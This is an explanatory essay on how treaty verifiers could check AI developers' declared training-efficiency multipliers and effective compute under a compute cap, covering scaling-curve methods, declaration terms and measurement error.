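# Verifying declared AI training-efficiency multipliers without exposing proprietary training methods

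## Why a limit on effective compute depends on a secret number

An efficiency multiplier is the computation a published standard method needs to train an AI model, divided by the computation a developer's own methods need to train an equally capable one. It matters to proposals for limiting AI development by treaty or law because a limit that counts only computation becomes looser each time methods improve. A limit that accounts for these improvements needs a figure for how good the methods are. Developers know that figure best, and they treat the methods behind it as trade secrets. Few researchers have written about how a rival could check the figure, and much of the relevant work comes from compute verification and arms control.

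### Compute, recipes and multipliers

To train a model, a developer runs it on a very large set of examples, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. This arithmetic is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of FLOP in a training run is its physical compute. 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at half their rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about eleven weeks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

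Physical compute appeals to regulators because outsiders can detect it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, notes that large training runs need big clusters and data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily than data or algorithms. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, adds that a developer can calculate a run's compute before it begins, and that a cloud provider can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or data. Some proposals would impose a hard ceiling on compute, including the treaty in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

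The same number of operations can produce a strong model or a weak one, depending on the training recipe. The recipe is everything that determines how well compute is used: the architecture (the model's layout), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting its internal numbers), the choice of data, the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment) and the order of the training stages. Researchers compare recipes using scaling curves, which plot the performance a recipe reaches against the compute used. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a hypothetical example in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. An innovation that Amodei would call a 2x "compute multiplier" shifts the whole curve, so that a $5 million model solves 40% and a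 $50 million model solves 60%.

An efficiency multiplier makes the same comparison in operations. Take a reference recipe, fixed and openly published, and ask how much compute it needs to reach a given performance. Divide by the compute the developer's own recipe needs to get there. Researchers call the result compute-equivalent gain. It can change with the size of the run and with the reference recipe chosen, so a bare figure means little. Effective compute follows by multiplication:

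effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

The answer comes out in FLOP of the reference recipe, or reference FLOP for short.

Developers use the term more loosely. Amodei measures gains in dollars and includes those from new hardware and better ways of running a model on existing chips. Software that keeps chips busier lowers costs but doesn't change the number of operations, so it adds nothing to an efficiency multiplier. Heim makes a similar point about the EU Act, which lists "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to revise its threshold. He notes that cheaper computation lets more developers reach a given number of FLOP but doesn't change what they can produce with it. A figure from a company's internal accounts could therefore be wrong for a treaty even if the company reported it honestly.

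A limit on training compute needs to account for the efficiency multiplier because improved training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. In his essay, Amodei cites a 2020 estimate by his team that algorithmic progress raised efficiency by about 1.68x a year, and guesses that the full rate, including hardware and running efficiency, had reached perhaps 4x by early 2025. If training methods alone improved at 4x, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10²⁶ next year, and a fixed cap on physical compute would admit models that its drafters meant to exclude. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes another problem. Pre-training, the long first stage on bulk data, once made up 90–99% of training compute. Developers now also rely heavily on synthetic data, reasoning training after the first stage, and distillation, in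 which one model learns from another's outputs. These methods raise capability, but regulatory counts often miss the compute they use.

### The ozone model and where it fails

Like a limit on effective compute, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 weights a physical quantity by its effect. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and gives each one an ozone-depletion potential, which is the damage a kilogram does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11, a former refrigerant. Halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, has a potential of 10, and the refrigerant HCFC-22 has 0.055. Countries multiply the tonnes of each chemical by its potential and add the results. The potentials are listed in the treaty and are the same in every country, and any competent laboratory can measure the properties they are based on. A government that wanted to cheat had to hide tonnes, because it could not claim a lower potential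 for its own halon. An efficiency multiplier, by contrast, differs from one developer to the next, changes with every improvement, and depends on methods that nobody outside the firm has seen.

### A cap of 10²⁷

Suppose an agreement caps each training run at 10²⁷ reference FLOP. A developer submits a declaration, which gives its multiplier and the conditions under which that multiplier holds. The declared multiplier is 3, so the developer may perform 10²⁷ ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10²⁶, physical FLOP, which is the eleven-week run on 100,000 chips. Inspectors count the chips, read the logs and find no violation.

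If the true multiplier is 10, the run is worth 3.3 × 10²⁷ reference FLOP, more than three times the cap, even though every chip is accounted for. An honest declaration would have allowed only 10²⁶ physical FLOP, or a little over three weeks on the same machines. To gain as much by hiding hardware, the developer would have had to conceal some 70,000 of its 100,000 chips for the full eleven weeks. The gain from a false declaration depends only on the ratio of the true multiplier to the declared one, so counting chips more carefully does not reduce it.

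A gap between 3 and 10 does not require an extraordinary breakthrough either. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2x, sometimes of about 2x and occasionally of about 10x. If gains compound, a developer that omits one 2x discovery and three 1.2x discoveries from its declaration understates the total by a factor of 2 × 1.2³, or about 3.5. The same gap equals roughly ten months of progress at 4x a year, or a little over two years at 1.68x. Those rates may already be out of date. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of that year, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors.

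### Heim's case against the unit

The fullest argument against regulating by effective compute comes from Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, in the 2024 article cited above and in a longer paper with Leonie Koessler later that year. Several of the objections concern what effective compute would measure, since calculating it requires choosing a measure of performance. Test loss, the model's prediction error on text it has not seen, changes smoothly with compute but is a weak indicator of what a model can do in practice. Benchmarks of practical skill are a better indicator, but they are easier to game and their scores can jump unpredictably. A training method might be three times as efficient by one measure and ten times by another, even if the developer reports both honestly.

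A multiplier also depends on when it is measured. Heim reports that fine-tuning and better prompting after the main training run can add as much capability as a 5x to 20x increase in training compute, while using very little computation. The timing of the measurement could therefore change a multiplier by more than the whole gap in the example. Timing also makes effective compute awkward to cap, because a cap has to apply before a run starts. Physical compute is usually known by then, but calculating effective compute requires an analysis of how the finished model performs.

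Heim found only a few papers on algorithmic efficiency, and their estimates varied widely. He also worried that a number combining compute and capability would look like a complete measure of risk and discourage further testing. He doubted that regulators should hold capability constant, since a society may learn to cope with models that once seemed dangerous.

The most important objections here are that checking effective compute may require proprietary information that checking physical compute does not, that regulators may lack the skill to use it, and that publishing it alongside physical compute would expose a firm's algorithmic progress. Anyone with both figures could divide effective compute by physical compute to get the multiplier, and this exposure could increase competition. Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation for the time being. They preferred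 thresholds in physical compute that agencies review regularly, and thought effective compute was best suited to companies' internal use, for example in deciding when a safety policy calls for a new round of tests.

Their subject was a threshold that triggers scrutiny, though, and errors matter more with a cap. If a trigger is off by a factor of three, a regulator examines a model it could have skipped or misses one it should have examined, but the same error in a cap lets a violation go unnoticed. Their alternative of lowering a physical limit each year also works less well for a cap, because the secret multiplier still matters even if the treaty never mentions it. The agency has to set the limit from what it knows of general progress, so a developer with an undisclosed multiplier of 10 can comply with a limit set for an industry multiplier of 3 and still exceed the effective compute the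 limit was meant to allow.

### What later work has answered

In 2024, Heim and Koessler hoped for a standard basket of benchmarks that could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, and something like it now exists. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest that the US government track frontier models with a unified score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and add private benchmarks so that companies cannot train for the test. This partly settles how to measure performance. But they would use the score to adjust how companies divide their compute, with minimums of perhaps 70% for serving outside users and 25% for openly published safety work. They do not convert it into reference FLOP, and a capability score alone does not show how much of the result came from the training recipe and how much from the chips.

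Research on efficiency has also grown but remains unsettled. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that depend on large compute from those that do not, but still treats how the two drivers interact as an open question. Physical compute is a less straightforward alternative than it looked. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), thresholds based on it will work only once regulators resolve several ambiguities about what to count.

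In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and commitments. Heim's worry that outsiders would see too little to judge looks weaker where a company trusts the outsider. But this arrangement is for friendly evaluators, and the same essay treats verification between democratic and authoritarian governments as a separate and harder step. Heim's objection about exposure still appears to hold.

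### How closely developers guard it

Developers now disclose less even about physical compute. Researchers once commonly published the number of operations used to train a model, but by 2024, as Heim notes, the figures in circulation for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 were estimates, probably because companies saw a competitive advantage in keeping the numbers secret.

They are even more wary about multipliers. In *Compute Multipliers*, a post on a machine-learning blog, jbetker (2023) recalls two podcast interviews in which Amodei used the term. Both times the topic was information security, and by this account Amodei ranked proprietary multipliers among Anthropic's most valuable corporate secrets. The blogger also declines to say where such gains might be found. The post is second-hand evidence, but Amodei's own statements agree with it. In the DeepSeek essay, he discusses efficiency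 at length and says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but he withholds the exact figure. At a public event in March 2025, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, thought they might be succeeding, and wanted more help from the US government to stop them.

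Most of this comes from one company, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing at the time for export controls and government protection. That gave him a reason to stress the value of what could be stolen. The DeepSeek case suggests that he was not exaggerating by much, since a lead in efficiency lasts about as long as the method stays private. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described its efficiency methods publicly, and Amodei expected American and Chinese laboratories to apply them soon if they had not already found them independently.

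### Confidence in the number, ignorance of the method

The verifier, who checks the declaration, may be a rival state, an international body or a third party that both sides accept. It wants to be confident that the declared number is correct, but it also has reason to avoid learning the training method. A developer will not willingly admit a verifier who would learn its method, and it is hard to accuse a verifier of stealing a method it never saw.

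In the most direct check, the verifier takes the developer's recipe and the reference recipe, trains models of several sizes with each, and compares the curves. This gives the verifier the multiplier, but also everything it would need to use the method itself. When the valuable part of the recipe is a few lines long, the developer may be able to redact little without breaking the test.

A developer might keep its training recipe secret and show only results. If its real multiplier is 10, it can still run last year's recipe honestly and demonstrate a multiplier of 3. This proves that the developer can achieve at least 3, but a cap on effective compute needs an upper bound. To rule out a stronger recipe, the verifier has to confirm that the recipe it tested is the one that ran on the declared chips, and the evidence for that is in the code, data and logs that the developer is protecting.

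Even a perfect check would reveal some information through its result. A rival that sees a declared multiplier rise from 3 to 10 within a year learns that a large improvement exists and roughly when the developer found it, which gives the rival a good reason to start looking for it.

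## Writing a declaration that can be checked

The declaration "our multiplier is 3" is too incomplete to be true or false. A verifier can test it only after both sides have agreed on the reference recipe, the measure of performance, the amount of compute at which the comparison holds, and the scope (which training stages and computation count). Otherwise, a verifier who finds 6 cannot tell whether the declaration is false or the two sides used different definitions.

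### One point on a curve

Researchers at first treated compute-equivalent gain as a single number. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, had a gain of 7.2x over the older architectures in their dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. Under a cap of 10²⁷ reference FLOP, the low end of that interval would allow a developer 3 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP, and the high end would allow 2.2 × 10²⁵.

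Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the number with a function. Take an old recipe A, a new recipe A′ and a fixed measure of performance. The function f(C) is then the one that satisfies

performance of A′ with compute C / f(C) = performance of A with compute C

for every C at which the comparison is possible. If A is the reference recipe and A′ is the developer's, f(C) is the efficiency multiplier at C. The C here counts reference FLOP, so a cap of 10²⁷ makes f(10²⁷) the value that matters. A developer that ran its comparison at 10²³ has measured f(10²³), which may be a different number.

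On a graph with logarithmic axes, the multiplier is the horizontal distance between the two recipes' scaling curves. If the curves are parallel, the multiplier is the same at every performance level, so it can be measured at any of them. If the developer's curve is steeper, the multiplier grows with compute. If the reference recipe stops improving before it reaches the developer's level, no amount of reference compute can match the developer's model, so the model's effective compute and the multiplier are undefined.

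### How far the number moves

Gundlach and colleagues trained small models to find the sources of past efficiency gains, in a paper they have since revised. They began with ablations, experiments that change one component at a time. Their baseline was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. Most components had little effect. A newer activation function gave a 1.17x efficiency gain, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44x, the AdamW optimizer 1.67x over an older one, and moving a normalization step 1.87x. The choice among common learning-rate schedules made less than a 5% difference.

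The combined gains were also smaller than multiplying the individual gains would imply. A modern transformer should have been 21.7x as efficient as an LSTM, the architecture that transformers displaced, but the measured gain was 7.9x. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the expected gain was 3.55x and the measured gain was 1.33x. Removing one part from a system built around it exaggerates what that part contributed. The researchers compare such an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in a Model T.

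A developer therefore cannot calculate its multiplier by multiplying the gains from its internal discoveries, and a verifier cannot refute a declaration that way. For the same reason, the earlier estimate that one 2x gain and three 1.2x gains come to about 3.5x is probably too high. The declaration has to compare whole recipes and state how to read the curves. Gundlach and colleagues took their combined figures from fitted scaling curves. When they used individual training runs instead, the 1.33x became 2.7x and the 7.9x became 5.9x.

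To see whether gains depend on scale, they trained transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text. They set aside a loss of 1.9 as irreducible, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can remove that error. To the rest they fitted

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where A is a constant and α sets how fast the loss falls. They found an α of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives a multiplier that grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it. At a loss of 5.3 the transformer's advantage was 7.9x, at a stricter 4.4 it was 29x, and at the compute levels of 2017 the fitted curves put it at about 77x.

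Growth at this rate could explain the whole difference between 3x and 10x even if no one lied. A recipe that measured 3x in tests a hundred times smaller than the capped run would give about 11x in the run itself.

Most improvements did not behave like this. The modern transformer and a version with 2017-style components had nearly the same α, 0.093 and 0.089, and the choice of optimizer also had little effect on α. Two present-day recipes may well differ by a roughly constant factor, but the parties can't assume so because a secret method could be an exception.

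The other important exception in the study was a rule for allocating compute. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, which became known as the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute efficiency is lost by following the older rule if the newer one is right. The loss first shrinks with scale and then grows, reaching 3.7x at the compute budgets of 2023. Extrapolated to 10²⁷ FLOP, their formula gives a loss of more than 300x. Nobody would train a model that inefficiently today, but a reference recipe that specified the architecture and not how to scale it would leave room for a dispute of that size.

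The choice of reference recipe can also determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of transformers trained with more compute every year, using a mixture-of-experts design in which only part of the model processes each word. The models' multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary transformers. If a treaty required a new declaration whenever the multiplier rose by half, developers would have to submit one almost every year under the first reference and never under the second. A recent reference recipe is better because its curve is more likely to run parallel to the developers' curves and less likely to flatten out below them.

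These experiments bear directly on efficiency multipliers, unlike most of the research a treaty would draw on, but they were tiny, with final runs that took three days on eight graphics processors. The curves fit closely within the range tested, so the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly secure there. The large figures are much less secure, because the researchers extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 100,000 times beyond the scale of their experiments, to estimate a total gain of 3,360x between 2012 and 2023. Changing the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction moves that total to as little as 485x or as much as 35,860x. The researchers also had little earlier work on scaling LSTMs to guide them, and better settings might narrow the transformer's advantage. They did not run experiments on data quality, and their study does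 not cover innovations after 2023.

### A term that companies left open

The companies that wrote effective compute into their safety rules left most of these terms undefined. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for testing models and adding safeguards, Anthropic (2023) promised new tests for dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute. It defined effective compute as "roughly the amount of compute it would have taken to train a ..." without improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning, and said it would track this through measures such as test loss. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for evaluations whenever there was a ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough".

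Thomas Larsen quoted both passages in an Alignment Forum post and objected that neither could be applied as written. Anthropic had named a measure but had not said which techniques belonged to the baseline, at what scale to compare, or how to treat methods that make a model more useful without lowering its loss. OpenAI had not defined the term. In Larsen's example, the baseline is an LSTM whose loss curve has flattened. Switching to a transformer could then count as a million-fold gain in effective compute, even if the real difference in capability was small. Larsen credited the argument mainly to conversations with Eli Lifland, one of the researchers behind the pacing proposal described earlier.

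When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it reported that the model solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38% for its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus. It also reported that the new model had not reached Anthropic's 4x threshold. Both statements may have been correct, since loss and coding skill can improve at different rates, but outsiders could not check the second statement using the threshold's published definition.

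Larsen would rather have companies use benchmark scores directly, for example by running thorough safety tests after every 5% improvement on a simple benchmark. That works for a company deciding when to test its own models, but a cap has to apply before the model has a score. Larsen also points out that developers can cheat on effective compute just as they can on a benchmark. A developer could make its model do badly on the chosen test and then claim that effective compute had not risen. Under a cap, this would give the developer a lower multiplier and therefore a larger allowance of physical compute.

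Anthropic itself had trouble making predictions in these units. In its 2023 policy, it aimed to have warning tests trigger at least 6x in effective compute before a dangerous capability arrived. In the October 2024 entry of its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, because its techniques could not predict it with confidence. Predicting when a dangerous capability will appear is harder than comparing two loss curves, but Anthropic had full access to its own training recipe, and a foreign verifier would have much less.

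Both companies have since moved away from the unit. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains no effective-compute trigger. The company now publishes risk reports every three to six months and adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A footnote in the policy still uses the idea, combining a 3x increase in compute with a 3x improvement in algorithmic efficiency to give a 9x "effective scaleup", but it again specifies no reference recipe or measure.

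OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its safeguards on what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds that the *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds. OpenAI may soon change these rules. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that a revision was under way, though two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's capability thresholds to the company's new model. Neither company's current policy contains a ready-made definition of effective compute that treaty drafters could use.

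### Deciding what counts

Effective compute is physical compute times the efficiency multiplier, and both factors must count the same operations. Suppose a developer's method needs one operation to generate synthetic data for every two operations of training, and its multiplier is 3 in a test that counts both. A cap of 10²⁷ reference FLOP then appears to allow 3.3 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP. If the developer uses all of that for training and leaves data generation out of its log, the true total is 5 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP, or 1.5 × 10²⁷ reference FLOP, which is 50% over the cap. Either including or excluding data generation might be acceptable if the developer did so for both factors, but mixing the two rules lets it exceed the cap.

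**Post-training gains.** Fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools require little physical compute, so almost all their benefit shows up in the multiplier. Heim put that benefit at 5x to 20x. Davidson and colleagues studied these methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which Larsen cites for cases where the same change yields different gains on different benchmarks. A declaration that omitted these methods would miss much of what a finished model can do.

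Including them raises the problem of methods that nobody has invented yet. A run that complied in March could exceed the cap in September because a user found a better way to prompt the model. A workable rule would count every method that the developer has on the declaration date and that costs no more than a stated amount, and leave later discoveries to the next declaration. Anthropic's 2023 policy is a precedent for both parts. It counted dangerous abilities that a model could reach through post-training for less than 1% of its total training cost, and it scheduled tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

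**Reasoning training** is a later stage in which a model practises on problems and learns to work through them at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues report that Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that moving from conventional to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a 10x increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. A developer that declared a multiplier of 3 for pre-training alone could therefore understate the multiplier for its finished model by up to that factor of 10.

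The declaration therefore has to count the reasoning stage, which affects its other terms. Test loss can miss the gain from this stage, so the measure needs to include problems that reward reasoning. The test also needs to limit computation per answer, because a reasoning model generally does better the longer it works. The reference recipe needs a reasoning stage too. Without one, it might never match the developer's model on hard problems, however much compute it used, which would leave the multiplier undefined.

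**Data quality.** Choosing better training text is part of the recipe, and it may now be the most valuable part. A September 2026 essay by Patel and Han is titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Older evidence suggests a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of datasets by Li and colleagues, who claimed a 10x gain for their own dataset but found most earlier web datasets within about 3x of one another, at scales of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also mention the Patel and Han essay as a sign that newer datasets could matter more.

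The effect of training data is difficult to score fairly. A model tends to have a lower loss on text that resembles its training data, so whoever picks the test text influences the result. To address this, the verifier can choose the test text and keep it hidden until the comparison. Loss also depends on the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model reads, so developers with different tokenizers can't compare their figures directly. Measuring loss per character avoids this problem.

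**Distillation from a larger model.** Suppose a developer trains a model with the full 10²⁷ reference FLOP, then uses its outputs to train a second model with only 10²⁶ physical FLOP. If the second model performs as well as the first, its multiplier is 10, regardless of what the same recipe could achieve without a teacher.

One possible rule adds the teacher's training compute to the student's. This is simple when the developer trained both models, though it counts the compute of a teacher with ten students ten times. If the teacher belongs to another company, the developer may not know how much compute its training used. The other rule treats the teacher as part of the recipe, so its contribution appears in the multiplier. This rule fits the definition of f(C) better, because the definition compares only compute and performance. It also works when the teacher belongs to another company,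 but it requires a new measurement whenever the teacher changes.

**Compute used to generate synthetic data.** Developers generate synthetic data by running existing models, often long before the training run that uses it, so this compute is easy to leave out. Counting all of it toward a run that used only part of the data is as bad. Each run should count compute in proportion to the share of the data it uses. Suppose a dataset took 10²⁵ FLOP to generate, and a small test run uses 1% of it. The test run takes 10²⁴ FLOP and matches 10²⁵ reference FLOP, so the multiplier is 10 before counting the data. Counting the entire dataset lowers the multiplier to 0.9, while counting only the 1% that the run used lowers it to 9.1.

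The declaration should also fix the ratio of training data to model size, or state the multiplier for the most efficient ratio. Developers often train a small model on far more data than would be most efficient, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. A comparison that used such a model would show a low multiplier, and the developer could then train the capped model at the most efficient ratio and get much more from each operation.

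### A model declaration

The form below applies these rules to the running example, a cap of 10²⁷ reference FLOP and a declared multiplier of 3. The entries are invented. The developer doesn't have to describe its method, but some fields are still sensitive. A rival could use them to learn how the developer divides its compute between stages and whether its advantage grows with scale, so the parties may want to show the completed form only to the verifier.

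| Field | Entry in the example | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The multiplier is at most 3.0 at 10²⁷ reference FLOP, for one named run | Whether the developer can satisfy the declaration by demonstrating an older, weaker recipe |
| Reference recipe | Agreed version 1, including its code, data, reasoning stage, settings at each size and rule for dividing compute between model size and data | Whether a different or badly scaled baseline explains the result |
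| Performance measure | Error per character on hidden text, and scores on hidden tasks chosen by the verifier; the highest resulting multiplier counts | Whether a model that is weak on one test but strong on others deserves a low multiplier |
| Compute scale | 2.0 at 10²³, 2.4 at 10²⁵ and 3.0 at 10²⁷ reference FLOP, the last by extrapolation | Whether a figure from small tests applies to the full run |
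| Reading the curves | Fitted curves through the best runs at each scale, using an agreed formula | Whether the parties should compare fitted curves or individual runs |
| Training shape | The most efficient ratio of data to model size, in the tests and in the run | Whether the developer lowered its multiplier by testing an inefficient shape |
| Post-training | All methods the developer has on the declaration date, up to 1% of training compute | Whether a later prompting trick turns a lawful run into a violation |
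| Reasoning training | Included, with a fixed limit on computation per answer | Whether the multiplier describes the pre-trained model or the finished one |
| Data selection | Included, with the compute used for filtering | Whether better data counts as part of the recipe |
| Distillation | No teacher model; adding one requires a new declaration | Whether a student's performance comes from its recipe or its teacher |
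| Synthetic data | Each run pays for the share of the data it uses | Whether the developer has hidden this compute or charged it all to a small test |
| Physical compute | 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP: 2.4 × 10²⁶ for pre-training, including filtering, 0.5 × 10²⁶ for reasoning and other post-training, and 0.4 × 10²⁶ for synthetic data | Whether the multiplier and the compute log cover the same operations |
| Expiry | When the run ends, after six months, or when the recipe changes, whichever comes first | Whether an old multiplier covers an improved recipe |

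## Estimating the multiplier from outside with reference models

A verifier can estimate a developer's multiplier without seeing the developer's code, data or training logs. The verifier needs the finished model, a count of the physical compute, and a family of openly published reference models to compare against. The method's weakness is that a small error in measuring performance becomes a large error in estimated compute, because performance improves very slowly with compute.

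### Reading compute off a curve

The verifier trains the reference recipe at several scales, perhaps 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, tests each model on the agreed measure and fits a scaling curve to the results. It then gives the developer's model the same test and uses the curve to find C_ref, the compute the reference recipe would have needed to do equally well. Dividing C_ref by the developer's physical compute gives the multiplier.

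When the measure is test loss, the curve has the same form as before, loss − E = A × C^(−a), with E for the irreducible loss and a for the exponent. Solving for compute gives

C_ref = (A / (loss − E))^(1/a)

In the running example, the developer's model should match a reference model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if the declared multiplier of 3 is true, and one trained with 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if the multiplier is really 10.

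Measuring loss requires more access to the model than running a benchmark. The verifier needs the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. Because later training stages change how a model predicts ordinary text, loss is measured most fairly on the copy saved at the end of pre-training, which developers rarely release. A benchmark needs only the model's answers, and it measures the finished model, including the effects of reasoning training.

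A single benchmark is too coarse to estimate the multiplier precisely, though. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, the research group Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, multipliers of 3 and 10 would differ by about 6 points. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone moves a score by about 3 points.

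The estimate also depends on how difficult the test is. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that better methods seem unimportant when the threshold is easy to reach and seem to explain almost everything when it is hard.

### Why physical compute cancels out

This procedure divides by physical compute to get the multiplier, and calculating effective compute multiplies by it again. Writing C_phys for physical compute,

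effective compute = C_phys × (C_ref / C_phys) = C_ref

The verifier therefore reads effective compute directly off the curve. It doesn't need the multiplier, or even a count of the developer's chips, to find out whether a finished model exceeded a cap of 10²⁷ reference FLOP.

It does need the multiplier to set a limit before training starts, when there is no model to test. The best it can do then is measure the developer's previous model and assume the same multiplier holds for the next run. That assumption can fail if the developer has since found better methods or if the next run is larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the effect of size with projections from Gundlach and colleagues' work. The projected efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 is 21,400x if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155x if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

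Hidden compute makes a developer look more efficient than it is. Suppose a developer with a true multiplier of 3 trains a model with 6.7 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP but reports only half of that. The model matches a reference model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Dividing the reference model's compute by the reported compute gives a multiplier of 6. The verifier cannot tell from this whether the developer hid chips or understated its multiplier, but the model is at twice the cap in both cases.

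The concealment also reduces the compute the developer is allowed in its next run. A verifier that accepts the figure of 6 will allow it only 1.7 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP. If the developer again reports half of what it uses, it uses 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same amount it could have used honestly. This correction works only if the verifier assesses the finished model correctly.

### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in compute

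If the reducible part of the loss falls with compute C as C^(−a), a 5% error in that part changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.05^(1/a). That factor is 1.7 for the a of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, and 1.4 for the 0.154 that they cite from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used a different tokenizer and different data. At equal compute, a model with a multiplier of 10 would have a reducible loss 11% lower than one with a multiplier of 3 if a is 0.093, and 17% lower if a is 0.154.

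These percentages apply to the reducible loss, which could be small in large training runs. The small transformers in the same experiments reached a loss of 5.3 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, of which 1.9 was irreducible. Nobody knows whether their curve holds up to 10²⁷ FLOP, but if it did, the reducible loss would fall from 3.4 to 0.26, and a 5% error would be 0.013 on a total loss of 2.16.

The irreducible loss is also uncertain, because researchers have to infer it from how the curve flattens, and the data may not be enough to estimate it well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* left it out of most of its statistical models for this reason. A wrong value makes little difference within the range of the reference models, where the fitted curve has to pass close to the measured points. Beyond the largest reference model, a wrong value can determine whether the declared multiplier is accepted.

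Suppose the curve just described is correct, the verifier has trained reference models at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer's model is exactly at the cap. If the verifier sets the irreducible loss at 1.9, it estimates 10²⁷ reference FLOP, which equals the cap. If it uses 1.8, it estimates 6.8 × 10²⁶ and concludes that the developer is well below the cap. If it uses 2.0, it estimates 2.1 × 10²⁷ and concludes that the developer is at about twice the cap.

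The effect of an error in the slope also grows with distance from the reference models. If the fitted a is 10% too high, a reading 100 times beyond the largest reference model is too low by a factor of 1.5, and one 10,000 times beyond is too low by a factor of 2.3.

The verifier could avoid extrapolation by training one reference model at the cap. It could then decide compliance by checking whether the developer's model is better than the reference model, with little need for a curve. Training the reference model would take about 33 weeks on the 100,000 H100 chips from the earlier example, and would produce a model as capable as the agreement allows from a recipe that anyone can read. A reference model at 10²⁶ FLOP would take a tenth of the compute, and the 10% error in slope would then shift a reading at the cap by only about 1.2x.

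### Trials of the method on public data

Researchers have used similar methods to estimate how fast training methods improve across the field. Their results indicate how well this method works with real models, and bear on how long a verifier can rely on an old multiplier.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* collected test results for more than 400 language models, about 231 of which came with enough information to use. The models dated from 2012 to 2023 and were measured by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. Instead of using a reference family, the paper fitted an equation that assumes loss depends on model size and the amount of data, and that improvements in methods make both more effective at a steady exponential rate. It compared about 90 versions of this equation by how well each predicted results left out of the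 fit.

The paper's preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7x a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The abstract of the published version gives a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64x to 1.5x a year.

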